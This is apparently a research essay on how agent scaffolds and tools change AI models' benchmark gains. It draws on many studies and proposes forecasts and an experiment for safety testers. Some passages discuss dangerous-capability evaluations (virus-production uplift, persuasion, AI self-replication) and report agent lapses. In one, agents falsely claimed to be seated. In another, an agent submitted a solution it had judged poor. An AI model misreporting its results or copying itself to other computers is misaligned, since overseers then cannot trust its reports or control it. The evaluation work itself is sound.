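### Explanations that don't involve feedback

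The simplest alternative to the feedback explanation is headroom, the idea that a domain's gain depends only on its baseline. If that were true, domains with equal baselines should gain equally, and the ranking of domains should change as models improve. The feedback explanation predicts neither, because the environment gives the same feedback whatever the baseline. In the best test so far, from *HARNESS²*, GLM-5 started from similar baselines on code, web and legal tasks but still gained the most on code. This suggests that headroom isn't the whole explanation.

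A weak starting scaffold can also inflate a gain. In that case, the gain should shrink when researchers measure it against a competent scaffold, even though the feedback hasn't changed. In *HARNESSFLOW*, the gain on WebShop shrank when Codex was the baseline.

How much a model gains from tools and scaffolding can depend on its training. If developers have already trained it to do well on the kind of task in one benchmark but not in another, its gains on the two should differ, even if both give equally rich feedback.

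Programmers have put more effort into scaffolds for code than into scaffolds for other fields, such as law. If that effort explains the gains in code, equal effort elsewhere should produce equal gains. Automatic scaffold builders make this easier to test. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks by 27.5 percentage points, from 48.8% with a single direct call. One of the four was BigToM, which tests reasoning about what other people believe. Large gains are evidently possible outside programming, though a single call is a much weaker baseline than a minimal loop. The automatic scaffolds still trailed one inspired by human designs on tasks whose reasoning is hard to turn into a fixed procedure.

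*SIA* (2026) describes another automatic builder, which worked on a legal benchmark, a program for graphics processors and a noise-removal task. For the graphics program, it built a parser that passed compiler errors to the model and a timer that measured each version. The legal questions produced no error messages, so it needed a substitute and built software that extracted the model's answer and a statistical classifier that re-ranked the candidate answers.

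Developer effort and feedback are also hard to separate, because a developer who can score a scaffold automatically can try many more versions of it. If code attracts effort because it is easy to check, then effort is partly a result of feedback rather than a competing explanation for the gain.

### Ten models in two scaffolds

Besides testing separate components, Hu and colleagues compared two complete scaffolds, the minimal loop mini-SWE-agent and the full product OpenCode, which has many more tools. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both and ranked the models within each family by an independent coding index. The tasks were 300 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, 70 program-rebuilding tasks from ProgramBench, and the 54 tasks of GitTaskBench, in which an agent has to work out how to use an existing code project to do a job.

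On repairs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, by contrast, OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1 little, helped the models in the middle more, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 34.3% of tasks in OpenCode and 33.7% in the minimal loop.

The decline among the Qwen models is only 10 tasks out of 300, so chance could explain much of it. Hu and colleagues collected results from the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified that show a larger decline. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures.

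| Scaffold | Model | Score in minimal loop | Gain in points | Share of headroom closed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
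| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Tools | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The gain fell in every unit. If headroom alone had caused the decline, the gain should have stayed roughly constant in one of the last two columns, so the stronger models seem to have needed these scaffolds less. However, leaderboard entries come from different teams, whose settings may differ.

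Guo and colleagues report a similar narrowing, but their comparison exaggerates it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% in six scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% in three. The second range mixes two models and omits Opus 4's lowest score. In the table above, Opus 4 alone differs by 5.6 points, from 67.6% in the minimal loop to 73.2% with the Tools scaffold.

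#### Longer tasks

On the other two benchmarks, the pattern reversed, and more capable models gained more. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models. When Hu and colleagues ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode added 8.8 points to Qwen3.7-Max's score and 7.3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had gained less than 1 point on repairs.

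DeepSeek-V4-Pro's baselines were 33.7% on repairs and 45.1% on ProgramBench, both fairly near the middle of the scale, so headroom can't easily explain that contrast. An agent can run commands and read the errors in both kinds of task, so feedback can't easily explain it either.

Hu and colleagues suggest two other reasons. One is that repairs are much shorter and follow a fairly fixed routine. The other is that developers may have trained their models specifically on repairs, which have attracted attention for years. The experiment can't separate these reasons, because the familiar tasks were also the short ones. Testing models on short, unfamiliar tasks would help separate them. If training is the main reason, a richer scaffold should help strong models on those tasks too.

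### The threshold between weakness and strength

Hu and colleagues write that a rich scaffold compensates for weak models on repairs and amplifies strong ones on longer tasks. It compensates by supplying something the model lacks, such as a reminder to run the tests, and amplifies by offering something only a capable model can use, such as subagents that need clear instructions.

One simple formula can produce both patterns. Let $p$ be the chance that the model solves a task in the minimal loop, $r$ the share of its remaining failures that the scaffold could prevent, and $u$ the chance that the model uses the scaffold well enough to prevent them. The gain is then

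$$G = u\,r\,(1-p)$$

As a model improves, $u$ rises but $1-p$ falls. The table uses invented figures, with $r$ fixed at 0.5.

| Model | $u$ | Short repair: baseline | Short repair: gain in points | Long rebuild: baseline | Long rebuild: gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 10% | 4.5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 40% | 15.0 | 10% | 22.5 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 80% | 9.0 | 40% | 27.0 |

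On short repairs, the gain peaks with the middle model, as it did in the DeepSeek family. On long rebuilds, the gain is still rising with the strong model, because that model fails most of the time without help. The threshold is the level of ability at which $u$ becomes large enough for the scaffold to make a noticeable difference. If the formula is right, even the weakest Qwen model was past the peak for repairs.

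The agents' behaviour is some evidence that $u$ varies. DeepSeek-R1 made only about 8 tool calls per repair in OpenCode, half as many as in the minimal loop. The Qwen models took about the same number of steps in OpenCode, but the weakest made 40 tool calls per task and the strongest made 72. A model that makes more calls doesn't necessarily use tools better, though, and R1 may have lacked practice with tools more than general ability.

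### Harder tasks of the same kind

Task difficulty can change the gain even when the kind of task and the feedback stay the same. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) built tasks for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They chained up to six simple subtasks and described the result as a single job. Tasks at level 1 averaged about 5 steps, and those at level 6 about 45.

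Without a scaffold, GPT-4.1 completed no tasks above level 3. Agent S3, a scaffold that adds planning and checks on intermediate steps, roughly doubled the model's success rate at level 1, to 36%, and raised it from zero to 10% at level 6. The gain was smaller at level 6 in percentage points (10, compared with about 18 at level 1), but larger relative to what the model could do alone.

The level 6 result is fragile because it represents about 5 successes in 50 tasks. A model graded each task, and in a separate test it wrongly accepted 12% of near misses. With the same scaffold, the success rate of the stronger GPT-5.1 also fell, from 62% at level 1 to 14% at level 6, while people completed 70% of a sample of the hardest tasks. These agents could see the effect of every action on the screen but often could not tell from it what the mistake was, and many repeatedly clicked the same wrong place.

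In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. Before collecting any data, he predicted that they would. He ran five models on GAIA's general questions in a plain loop, a scaffold that writes a complete plan before acting, and one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each Claude model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds.

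| Model, from weakest to strongest | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

The prediction held for the easier questions but failed for the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the three roles. This resembles the difference between short repairs and long rebuilds, though GAIA provides less feedback than either. Haiku's difference on the easier questions came partly from doing much worse when it had to write a complete plan first.

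These figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault. If those attempts count as failures, Opus's difference on the harder questions falls from 28 points to 14. The plain loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the comparison combines the effects of tools and structure. General ability can't explain all of the variation, because GPT-5.5, another leading model, varied by only 6 points on the harder questions.

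### More elaborate scaffolds

If scaffolds add less as models improve, most of their benefit may come from a few basic components. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Harness Engineering*, after reading the source code of eleven coding agents. They suggest that, for a fixed model and set of tasks, success follows a "roughly concave curve" as the scaffold becomes more complex. Below some minimum, the agent can't work at all. Adding a command line, a file tool and a file of project notes then brings large gains, but further additions do little to raise the share of tasks solved.

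Barbaste and colleagues call this curve a guiding intuition and did not measure it. Testing it would require a measure of complexity and runs of increasingly complex scaffolds with the same model on the same tasks. The ProgramBench results suggest at least two corrections. Success doesn't always rise towards a plateau, because some additions, such as compressed history and general subagents, lowered the score. The curve also depends on the model, since most models showed no consistent gain from OpenCode while the strongest gained 7 to 9 points.

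The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code, while Codex has more than a million. Barbaste and colleagues found that much of the extra code in products goes into safety, the user interface and support for extensions. Work on these features would not raise a benchmark score, so only part of the effort spent on coding scaffolds could explain their gains.

#### METR's comparison

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the engineering in commercial scaffolds helps on long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code with its time horizon in ReAct, a minimal loop. It made the same comparison for GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, which generates several possible actions at each step, has other model calls rate them, and carries out the highest-rated one.

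To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its horizon.

This is good evidence against a large advantage for commercial scaffolds on METR's tasks, but not against scaffolds in general. Triframe is more elaborate than a minimal loop, and METR did not test models limited to a single reply. The commercial scaffolds are also designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it instead of starting again.

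### Training that takes over the scaffold's work

Many scaffolds impose habits on a model, such as planning before acting or checking an answer before submitting it. A model can also learn these habits through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

In a small controlled experiment, *PATS* (2026) trained two copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on household tasks in a text game, but gave only one copy written advice during training. Afterwards, without any advice, that copy assigned a higher probability to 24 successful solutions that the original model had produced with the advice. It had evidently learned some of the advice, although the probability of 24 solutions is a less direct measure of this than success on new tasks.

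*SkillScaffold* (2026) measured success on four interactive benchmarks and tracked training tasks on which written advice had helped an early version of the model. Unaided success on these tasks rose by 16.6 to 65.0 points in later versions, though the increase on WebShop could be chance. Ordinary practice may account for part of the improvement. During training, the advice raised success by 21.1 points on tasks where every unaided attempt had failed, but lowered it by 2.3 points where every unaided attempt had succeeded. Software repair showed the same pattern of help compensating for weakness.

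A scaffold can even hinder a model after training. In *Training with Harnesses* (2026), models learned from their own scaffolded work and then did as well or better without the scaffold. On legal questions, one trained model had learned to recall several possible criminal charges and compare them. The scaffold, when restored, supplied similar past cases that often pointed to an obvious but wrong charge.

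Models can also learn these habits without reinforcement learning. In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) trained models with 9 and 35 billion parameters on records of GPT-5.5 answering questions about code, gradually removing the answer checks, the prescribed workflow and the record of progress from the training examples. Some of the trained models scored nearly as well with tools alone as the original models did with the full scaffold. The improvement was uneven, and more training did not always help. The models still needed the tools to search and read the code.

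#### Limits to absorption

A model may be able to perform every step of a scaffold's procedure without being able to carry out the whole procedure on its own. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives the example of finding a route through a network. The model only has to say whether two points are directly connected. The scaffold queries it repeatedly, keeps a list of the points reached, and determines whether a route exists. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a fixed-depth model limited to a short chain of reasoning can't solve every such problem alone.

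Their experiment on competition maths used Qwen3-1.7B. A scaffold that combined solutions from 85 model calls reached 43.6%. After training on records of that process, the same model reached only about 36% in a single pass. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In separate experiments on simpler tasks, a less complex scaffold or a longer chain of reasoning also helped. The limit may therefore matter less for leading models, which are larger and can reason at length before they answer.

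Training also can't supply facts that a model can only learn by acting, such as what a new project's tests expect.

### Why checkable domains may now gain less

Automatic checking makes a domain suitable for reinforcement learning as well as for scaffolding. A test suite that lets a scaffold reject a deployed model's wrong repairs can also score millions of practice repairs during training. Developers can therefore teach models to plan, test and revise most easily in the domains where scaffolds once supplied those steps. This training improves the model's performance without a scaffold, so the same scaffold then adds less.

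The following invented figures show how the ranking of two domains could reverse:

| Domain | Earlier model: minimal loop → rich scaffold | Gain | Later model: minimal loop → rich scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 30% → 55% | 25 | 68% → 75% | 7 |
| Legal work | 40% → 52% | 12 | 46% → 57% | 11 |

Programming still improves more in total, from 30% to 75%, but most of the improvement now comes from the model itself. A pre-release test would therefore detect more of it than before.

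The evidence for such a shift is indirect. The gains on software repair shrank with stronger models, METR found no clear advantage for commercial scaffolds, and UK AISI saw signs that its two trends were converging. None of these results isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, and the training experiments above used small open models. A direct test would measure the scaffold gain on the same tasks before and after a model's reinforcement learning, then repeat the comparison in a domain the training left out.

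Training can also make a model more dependent on a particular scaffold. That may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much worse on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard scaffold than in the one that preserves its private reasoning. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex downloads different instructions and tool settings for each model, so the company can adjust the scaffold for each new model it releases. A model that has learned to plan and test may therefore gain little from a scaffold that prompts it to do so, but lose a lot in one that discards its reasoning.

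## Predicting gains in unmeasured domains

Some of the domains where safety testers most need to know the scaffold gain are the slowest or most dangerous to measure. In a write-up for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, Eli and Joel tried forecasting the gain instead. They extended Davidson and colleagues' survey to estimate how fast post-release gains grow. They call their estimates very rough and conclude that the existing data are insufficient. One weakness they name is that the forecast relies on an ill-defined "average task", which can't show whether computer intrusion will gain more than laboratory work.

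### Choosing a design and estimating a score

Kim and colleagues tested prediction more directly. They fitted a regression, a formula that estimates one quantity from several others, to 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design (a single agent or one of four kinds of team). The inputs included the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score. To test the formula, they fitted it to four fifths of the combinations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every combination.

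The predictions accounted for about 37% of the variation in scores. But when Kim and colleagues used the formula to choose among the five designs, they picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations. Random choice would be right 20% of the time, and a formula based on ability alone was right 54% of the time.

Choosing is easier because some errors cancel. Suppose the formula predicts 60% for a single agent and 50% for a team, and the true scores are 40% and 30%. Both predictions are 20 points too high, but the choice is right. More generally, the score of scaffold $s$ in domain $d$ splits into

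$$y_{ds} = \mu + D_d + S_s + I_{ds}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $D_d$ is how easy the domain is, $S_s$ is how good the scaffold is in general, and $I_{ds}$ is how much better or worse it does in this domain than the other terms suggest. Anyone choosing a scaffold for one domain can ignore $D_d$, because it is the same for all of them. If 0 stands for the minimal loop, the scaffold gain is

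$$G_d = (S_s - S_0) + (I_{ds} - I_{d0})$$

To compare the gains in programming and law, we subtract one $G$ from the other. The $S$ terms cancel too, leaving only the $I$ terms. The claim that feedback-rich domains gain the most therefore depends only on the $I$ terms, and success at choosing a design within a domain is weak evidence that anyone can predict them.

The 87% also comes from benchmarks that were already in the data. When Kim and colleagues left out one benchmark and used the other five to predict its results, they had trouble predicting absolute scores. The formula did better with new models on a familiar benchmark, where its predictions for teams were off by about 6 points on average.

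The study also doesn't show what tools contribute. Kim and colleagues varied how agents coordinate but gave every design on a given benchmark the same tools. The number of tools ranged from 2 to 16 but varied only between benchmarks, so the regression can't separate the effect of more tools from any other difference between benchmarks. A version with only ability, tools and agents accounted for 36.0% of the variation. Adding sixteen parameters raised this to 37.3%, a small improvement compared with the 17-point standard deviation between rounds of testing. The full version was the worst of the four they compared by a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

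A single measure of difficulty also predicts gains poorly. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and the Minecraft tasks 0.42, but teams of agents did far better than a single agent on financial analysis and far worse on the Minecraft tasks. A useful prediction needs more specific features, such as how well a task divides into subtasks.

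### Features to rate before a test

The mechanisms in the preceding sections suggest six features:

| Feature | What to find out | What favours a large gain |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | How soon it arrives and whether it identifies the fault | It arrives in seconds and contains a fact the model couldn't infer |
| Verifier | The share of wrong answers it accepts | Almost none |
| Subgoals | Whether each part of the task has its own check | Most parts do |
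| Retrievable information | The share of failures that a search or calculation could prevent | A large share |
| Retries | What another attempt costs and whether the agent can undo a failed one | Retries are cheap and leave no lasting damage |
| Headroom | The score in a minimal loop and the highest possible score | The model often fails, but not always |

A rater can judge most of these by inspecting the environment. For headroom and retrievable information, the rater also needs to run the model in a minimal loop and have an expert read perhaps 30 of the failures. To rate a verifier, the rater can give it 50 answers known to be wrong. If it rejects all 50, it probably accepts fewer than 6% of wrong answers, since a verifier that accepts 6% would reject all 50 only about 5% of the time. The wrong answers should come from the model under test, because those are the mistakes the verifier will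 have to catch.

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because some features are useful only in combination. A judge may explain exactly why a brief failed, but that does little for a client who can't bring the case again. Feedback and verifiers both depend on retries being practical, while a search engine can help without them. The rater should therefore look for a set of features that together make improvement possible, such as diagnostic feedback and easy retries.

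Delay limits how many times an agent can retry. If an edit takes four minutes and the tests take one, an agent can make 96 attempts in eight hours. If a laboratory cycle takes a week, an eight-week project allows only eight attempts. The ratings also apply only to a specified model, because a weak model may be unable to use feedback that a strong one can.

### Medical tasks

Medical tasks provide a first test of these ratings, but the ratings were made after the results, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five existing scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores. The scaffold accounted for 12%, the match between scaffold and model for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the rest.

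The table gives the difference between the best and worst scaffold scores, calculated from Wang and colleagues' data, for the three models they feature: Qwen3.6, Gemma4 and GPT-OSS, in that order.

| Task | Notable features | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in a long patient history | The answer is on file, but nothing signals a wrong answer | 19; 29; 44 |
| Handling a case in hospital web portals | Every action changes the page | 15; 10; 26 |
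| Choosing and calculating risk scores | Large headroom, exact arithmetic | 5; 7; 4 |
| Completing data workflows, such as matching patients to trials | Large headroom, many separate items to check | 8; 4; 4 |

The first two rows fit the ratings. Patient histories have the most retrievable information, so scaffolds that search and store text in different ways should differ most there. The web portals respond to every action and come second for all three models.

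The other two rows are misses. Scaffolds made little difference on the risk scores, even though a program can do the arithmetic and there was plenty of room to improve, with no scaffold raising a featured model above 16%. Agents were about twice as good at choosing the right calculators as at obtaining the right values. In the trial-matching tasks, agents could have checked each trial against the patient's record, but they returned between 14 and 34 trials on average when about 5 were suitable. A workflow earns credit only if it passes every check, so a scaffold can improve parts of the work without changing the score.

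The ratings also omit whether the agent delivers an answer at all. Wang and colleagues compared answer rates with scores on questions that agents had answered in all five scaffolds. For the calculations and patient histories, answer rates differed more across scaffolds than scores did in nine of ten cases. In eight of the ten, scores on the shared questions differed by only 2 to 6 points, while answer rates differed by as much as 54. Part of the apparent success with patient histories may therefore come from scaffolds that made sure the agent submitted something.

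Wang and colleagues built a scaffold with three mechanisms they could turn off separately. The table shows the change in score, in points, when they turned one off, first for Qwen3.6 and then for GPT-OSS.

| Switched off | Patient histories | Web portals |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of old messages | −12; +6 | −39; −17 |
| A plan shown at every step | −4; −1 | 0; −18 |
| A direct list of tools | −14; −6 | 0; −15 |

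Without summaries, Qwen3.6's history outgrew its limit in 67 of 72 attempts at the web tasks. That limit was deliberately small, and the five existing scaffolds needed summaries in only 2% to 5% of attempts. Without the direct list of tools, models had to search for a tool and then call it through a second command. They often called it by name instead, and the scaffold rejected the call. Qwen3.6 made this mistake in 95 of 96 attempts at the calculations. The error messages helped it recover from a problem the scaffold had created, and it ended with the same score but used three times as many tokens.

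### Robots and simulated bodies

Embodied control means acting through a robot or a simulated body. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that accept images and text on the Embodied Agent Arena, a set of 1,000 cases. All the tests used a minimal scaffold, so the results don't measure how much scaffolding helps. The records do show whether feedback led to success, which is necessary for a feedback loop to help.

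Feedback in these tasks is fast but often doesn't show whether the task succeeded. If an agent writes a faulty program to move a robot arm, it gets an error message at once. If the program runs but the gripper misses the block, it may get no error message. The agent can retry, but each attempt starts from whatever state the last one left behind. These ratings imply that error messages will help agents fix many programs but complete few tasks.

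The results from CALVIN, in which a simulated arm must achieve five goals in order, match this closely. Of 100 attempts, 65 included a program error. In 62 of those, the agent later ran a program without an error, but only 3 of the 65 achieved all five goals. Of 30 attempts with no program error, 24 also failed. On one sequence, DeepSeek's model lost its hold on a block, had to retrieve it again, and needed 37 rounds to finish what Claude Opus 5.5 finished in 18.

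The ratings also imply that an unreliable check brings little benefit. When a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model reviewed its own answers to 18 questions about spatial relations, it corrected one wrong answer and changed two right answers to wrong ones. With close-up crops of the images, it corrected two and got four wrong that had been right.

Other results are harder to explain by rating the environment alone. In a task that required placing a sphere in a bin, the software told DeepSeek four times that its gripper wasn't holding the sphere. The feedback was fast, accurate and specific, but DeepSeek never secured the sphere. Opus 5.5 confirmed its grasp and finished the task. In a text-only science task, DeepSeek spent three of its eight permitted rounds inspecting its surroundings, then used up the rest with 89 actions left. An estimate of how easily an agent can retry has to account for whichever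 resource runs out first, which here was the number of rounds.

### Predictions for four domains

The ratings in the next table and the predictions after it are inferences from the evidence so far. Nobody has tested them.

| Feature | Wet-lab biology | Persuasion | Self-replication | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Hours or days, often specific | Instant replies, hidden attitudes | Seconds, usually specific | Seconds for code, weeks for large experiments |
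| Wrong answers accepted | Few by a laboratory test | Many by the agent's own judgement | Almost none, since a copy runs or doesn't | Few for speed, many for importance |
| Checkable subgoals | Some | Few | Most | Most of the engineering |
| Retrievable information | Much for design, little for handling | Some | Some | Some |
| Retries | Slow and costly | Each needs a new person | Cheap, except where a failure closes an account | Cheap only at small scale |
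| Headroom | Large for novices | Unknown | Shrinking | Varies by task |

#### Wet-lab biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading chat models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

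So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. People with models got further on average, and a pooled analysis estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also gives reason to be cautious about forecasts, since specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of people with models to finish and 12% of those without.

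The trial measures the effect of having a chat model, not the effect of moving the same model from a plain scaffold to a richer one. Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the effect of added scaffolding and tools. The models are also more than a year old.

Some details suggest where tools would matter. Models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and software can catch some of these mistakes before lab work begins. Sequencing results were specific but took up to 24 hours. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because text is a poor way to teach people how to handle cells.

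Tools and a feedback loop should improve written designs much more than they improve a novice's completion of the physical work. A trial could test this prediction by giving novices the same model with and without the scaffold. The prediction would be wrong if the scaffold raised the log-odds of completing the physical work by at least as much as it raised the log-odds of a correct design.

#### Persuasion

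*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 written conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after the conversation. On a 100-point scale, the models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. Two of the study's experiments are relevant here, although none of its four research questions concerns scaffolds or tools.

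In one experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching. They saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. In the other experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length. Its persuasiveness fell by 4.2 points, which erased its advantage over the coached debaters. Changing speed and message length, which any scaffold can control, therefore had a clear effect without adding feedback. Detailed feedback had no clear effect on people, though models might learn more from such feedback than people do.

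If message length and speed are held fixed, a loop that revises its strategy after each reply should add less than a search engine that supplies relevant facts. A randomised comparison in which the loop added more would refute this prediction.

This applies to a single conversation. A campaign can also get feedback by surveying people afterwards and comparing strategies across thousands of conversations, but this is expensive. The debaters held about 1,000 conversations, and the estimate of the AI's lead over them still had a margin of error of 1.5 points either way, so a campaign would need a large experiment to tell two good strategies apart.

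#### Self-replication

In self-replication, an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running. UK AISI reports that success on its simplified tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it found no evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. The rise can't be credited to scaffolds, because the models improved over the same period.

Technical steps, such as configuring a server, resemble ordinary command-line work. Errors appear at once, and a model can easily confirm that a program is running. When a step depends on a company's approval, however, the company may refuse without giving a reason and may not allow another attempt. Scaffolds should therefore add much more on the technical steps. If so, a test with a minimal loop will understate technical ability more than most other abilities, at least until models succeed without help. Equal gains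 on both kinds of step, from similar baselines and with the same model and budget, would refute this prediction.

#### AI research

Much AI research consists of improving a measured quantity, such as the speed of a program. The agents in *AUTOLAB* did this, and one model scored three times as high with one scaffold as with another. Other parts of research can't be measured quickly. A scientist may wait years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and reviewers often disagree about whether it was.

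The prediction is that scaffolds will help models far more with optimising a given measure than with choosing questions or interpreting results. To test it, researchers could have the same model carry out whole projects with and without a rich scaffold, at equal cost, then have experts rate the projects without knowing which ones used the scaffold. The prediction would be wrong if the scaffold improved these ratings by as many standard deviations as it improved scores on optimisation tasks.

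### Simulators and substitute checks

A domain's rating can change when someone builds a faster check. Software can test a DNA design before a laboratory does, a small training run can stand in for a large one, and a language model can simulate a voter. Each gives faster feedback and makes retries easier.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's designs would work in the laboratory, and that a simulator decides which ones to send there. The verifier formula gives the share of accepted designs that work:

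| Simulator | Accepts working designs | Accepts failing designs | Accepted designs that work | Laboratory trials per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 90% | 10% | 32% | 3 |
| Uninformative | 90% | 90% | 5% | 20 |
| Misleading | 30% | 60% | 2.6% | 39 |

The informative simulator saves about 17 trials for every success. The misleading one doubles the work, even though the agent's simulated results look excellent. An informative simulator can also become misleading, because an agent repeatedly revising its designs to raise the simulated score will tend to find the simulator's faults. For example, if a simulated voter is persuaded by any long list of figures, the agent will learn to write long lists.

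In an Embodied Agent Arena task that required sitting on a couch, two models issued the command to sit, reported that they were seated, and stopped. They treated the command as proof of the result, which is a poor substitute for checking it, and a hidden check found that neither was seated.

Written standards can mislead in a similar way. UK AISI found that non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who used only the internet. It confirmed some protocols in a real laboratory, so its scoring was a reasonable guide to whether a protocol was feasible. But the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in who could complete the physical work. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different tasks and participants, but they show why a protocol score can't stand in for a laboratory result.

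A modest number of real trials can expose a bad simulator. If developers test 20 designs that the simulator accepted, about six should work with the table's informative simulator, and probably none or one with the misleading one. They would have to repeat the trials after the agent has spent time optimising against the simulator, because the first trials can't reveal faults that the agent finds later.

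### An experiment to separate the mechanisms

None of the studies above varied all the mechanisms independently. A suitable experiment would use one scaffold with five switches:

- *Error messages:* the model receives either the real message or a neutral note of similar length.
- *Answer checking:* the scaffold either uses a verifier to decide when to stop or submits one of its attempts at random.
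- *Subgoals:* the agent works either in parts or on the whole task at once.
- *Tools:* search and calculation are either available or not, in a workspace where the agent can't test its answer.
- *Record:* the agent keeps either full notes or only its most recent messages.

Five switches have 32 combinations. A carefully chosen half of these is enough to estimate the effect of each switch and each pair, if interactions among three or more are small. With 16 combinations, six domains, three models of different strength, 50 tasks per domain and three repetitions, the experiment needs 43,200 runs, more than five times as many as Wang and colleagues carried out.

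Every version should use the same number of tokens, including those used by judges and summaries. A version that finishes early would use its remaining tokens on blind retries. A shared upper limit isn't enough, because when Wang and colleagues set one, turning off a single mechanism still changed actual use to anywhere from 0.2 to 3.2 times the original amount.

Testing the switches in pairs is as important as testing them individually. In the earlier 20-step example, splitting a task helps only if something checks the parts, so the subgoal switch should have little effect when answer checking is off. The same data would address how well different enhancements combine, which Eli and Joel consider a priority. If error messages alone add 0.5 to the log-odds and answer checking alone adds 0.8, the two together should add 1.3. A smaller total would mean that their effects partly overlap.

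The experiment should also vary the feedback within each domain. Agents would do programming tasks with and without error messages, and review contracts containing planted contradictions with and without a program that reports which clauses conflict. If feedback explains the large gains in programming, contract review with these reports should improve about as much as programming with error messages, and programming without error messages should lose its lead. If the gains instead come from the training and engineering effort that developers have devoted to code, programming should stay ahead with or without feedback.

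Before any runs, independent raters would score the six domains on the features above and publish a ranking of the domains by expected gain. A random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of being exactly right.

A much smaller version could come first, with error messages and answer checking switched on and off independently. Wang and colleagues' switches did not cover these two mechanisms. With two domains, two models, 100 tasks per domain and three repetitions, it would take 4,800 runs, fewer than the 8,025 in the medical study.
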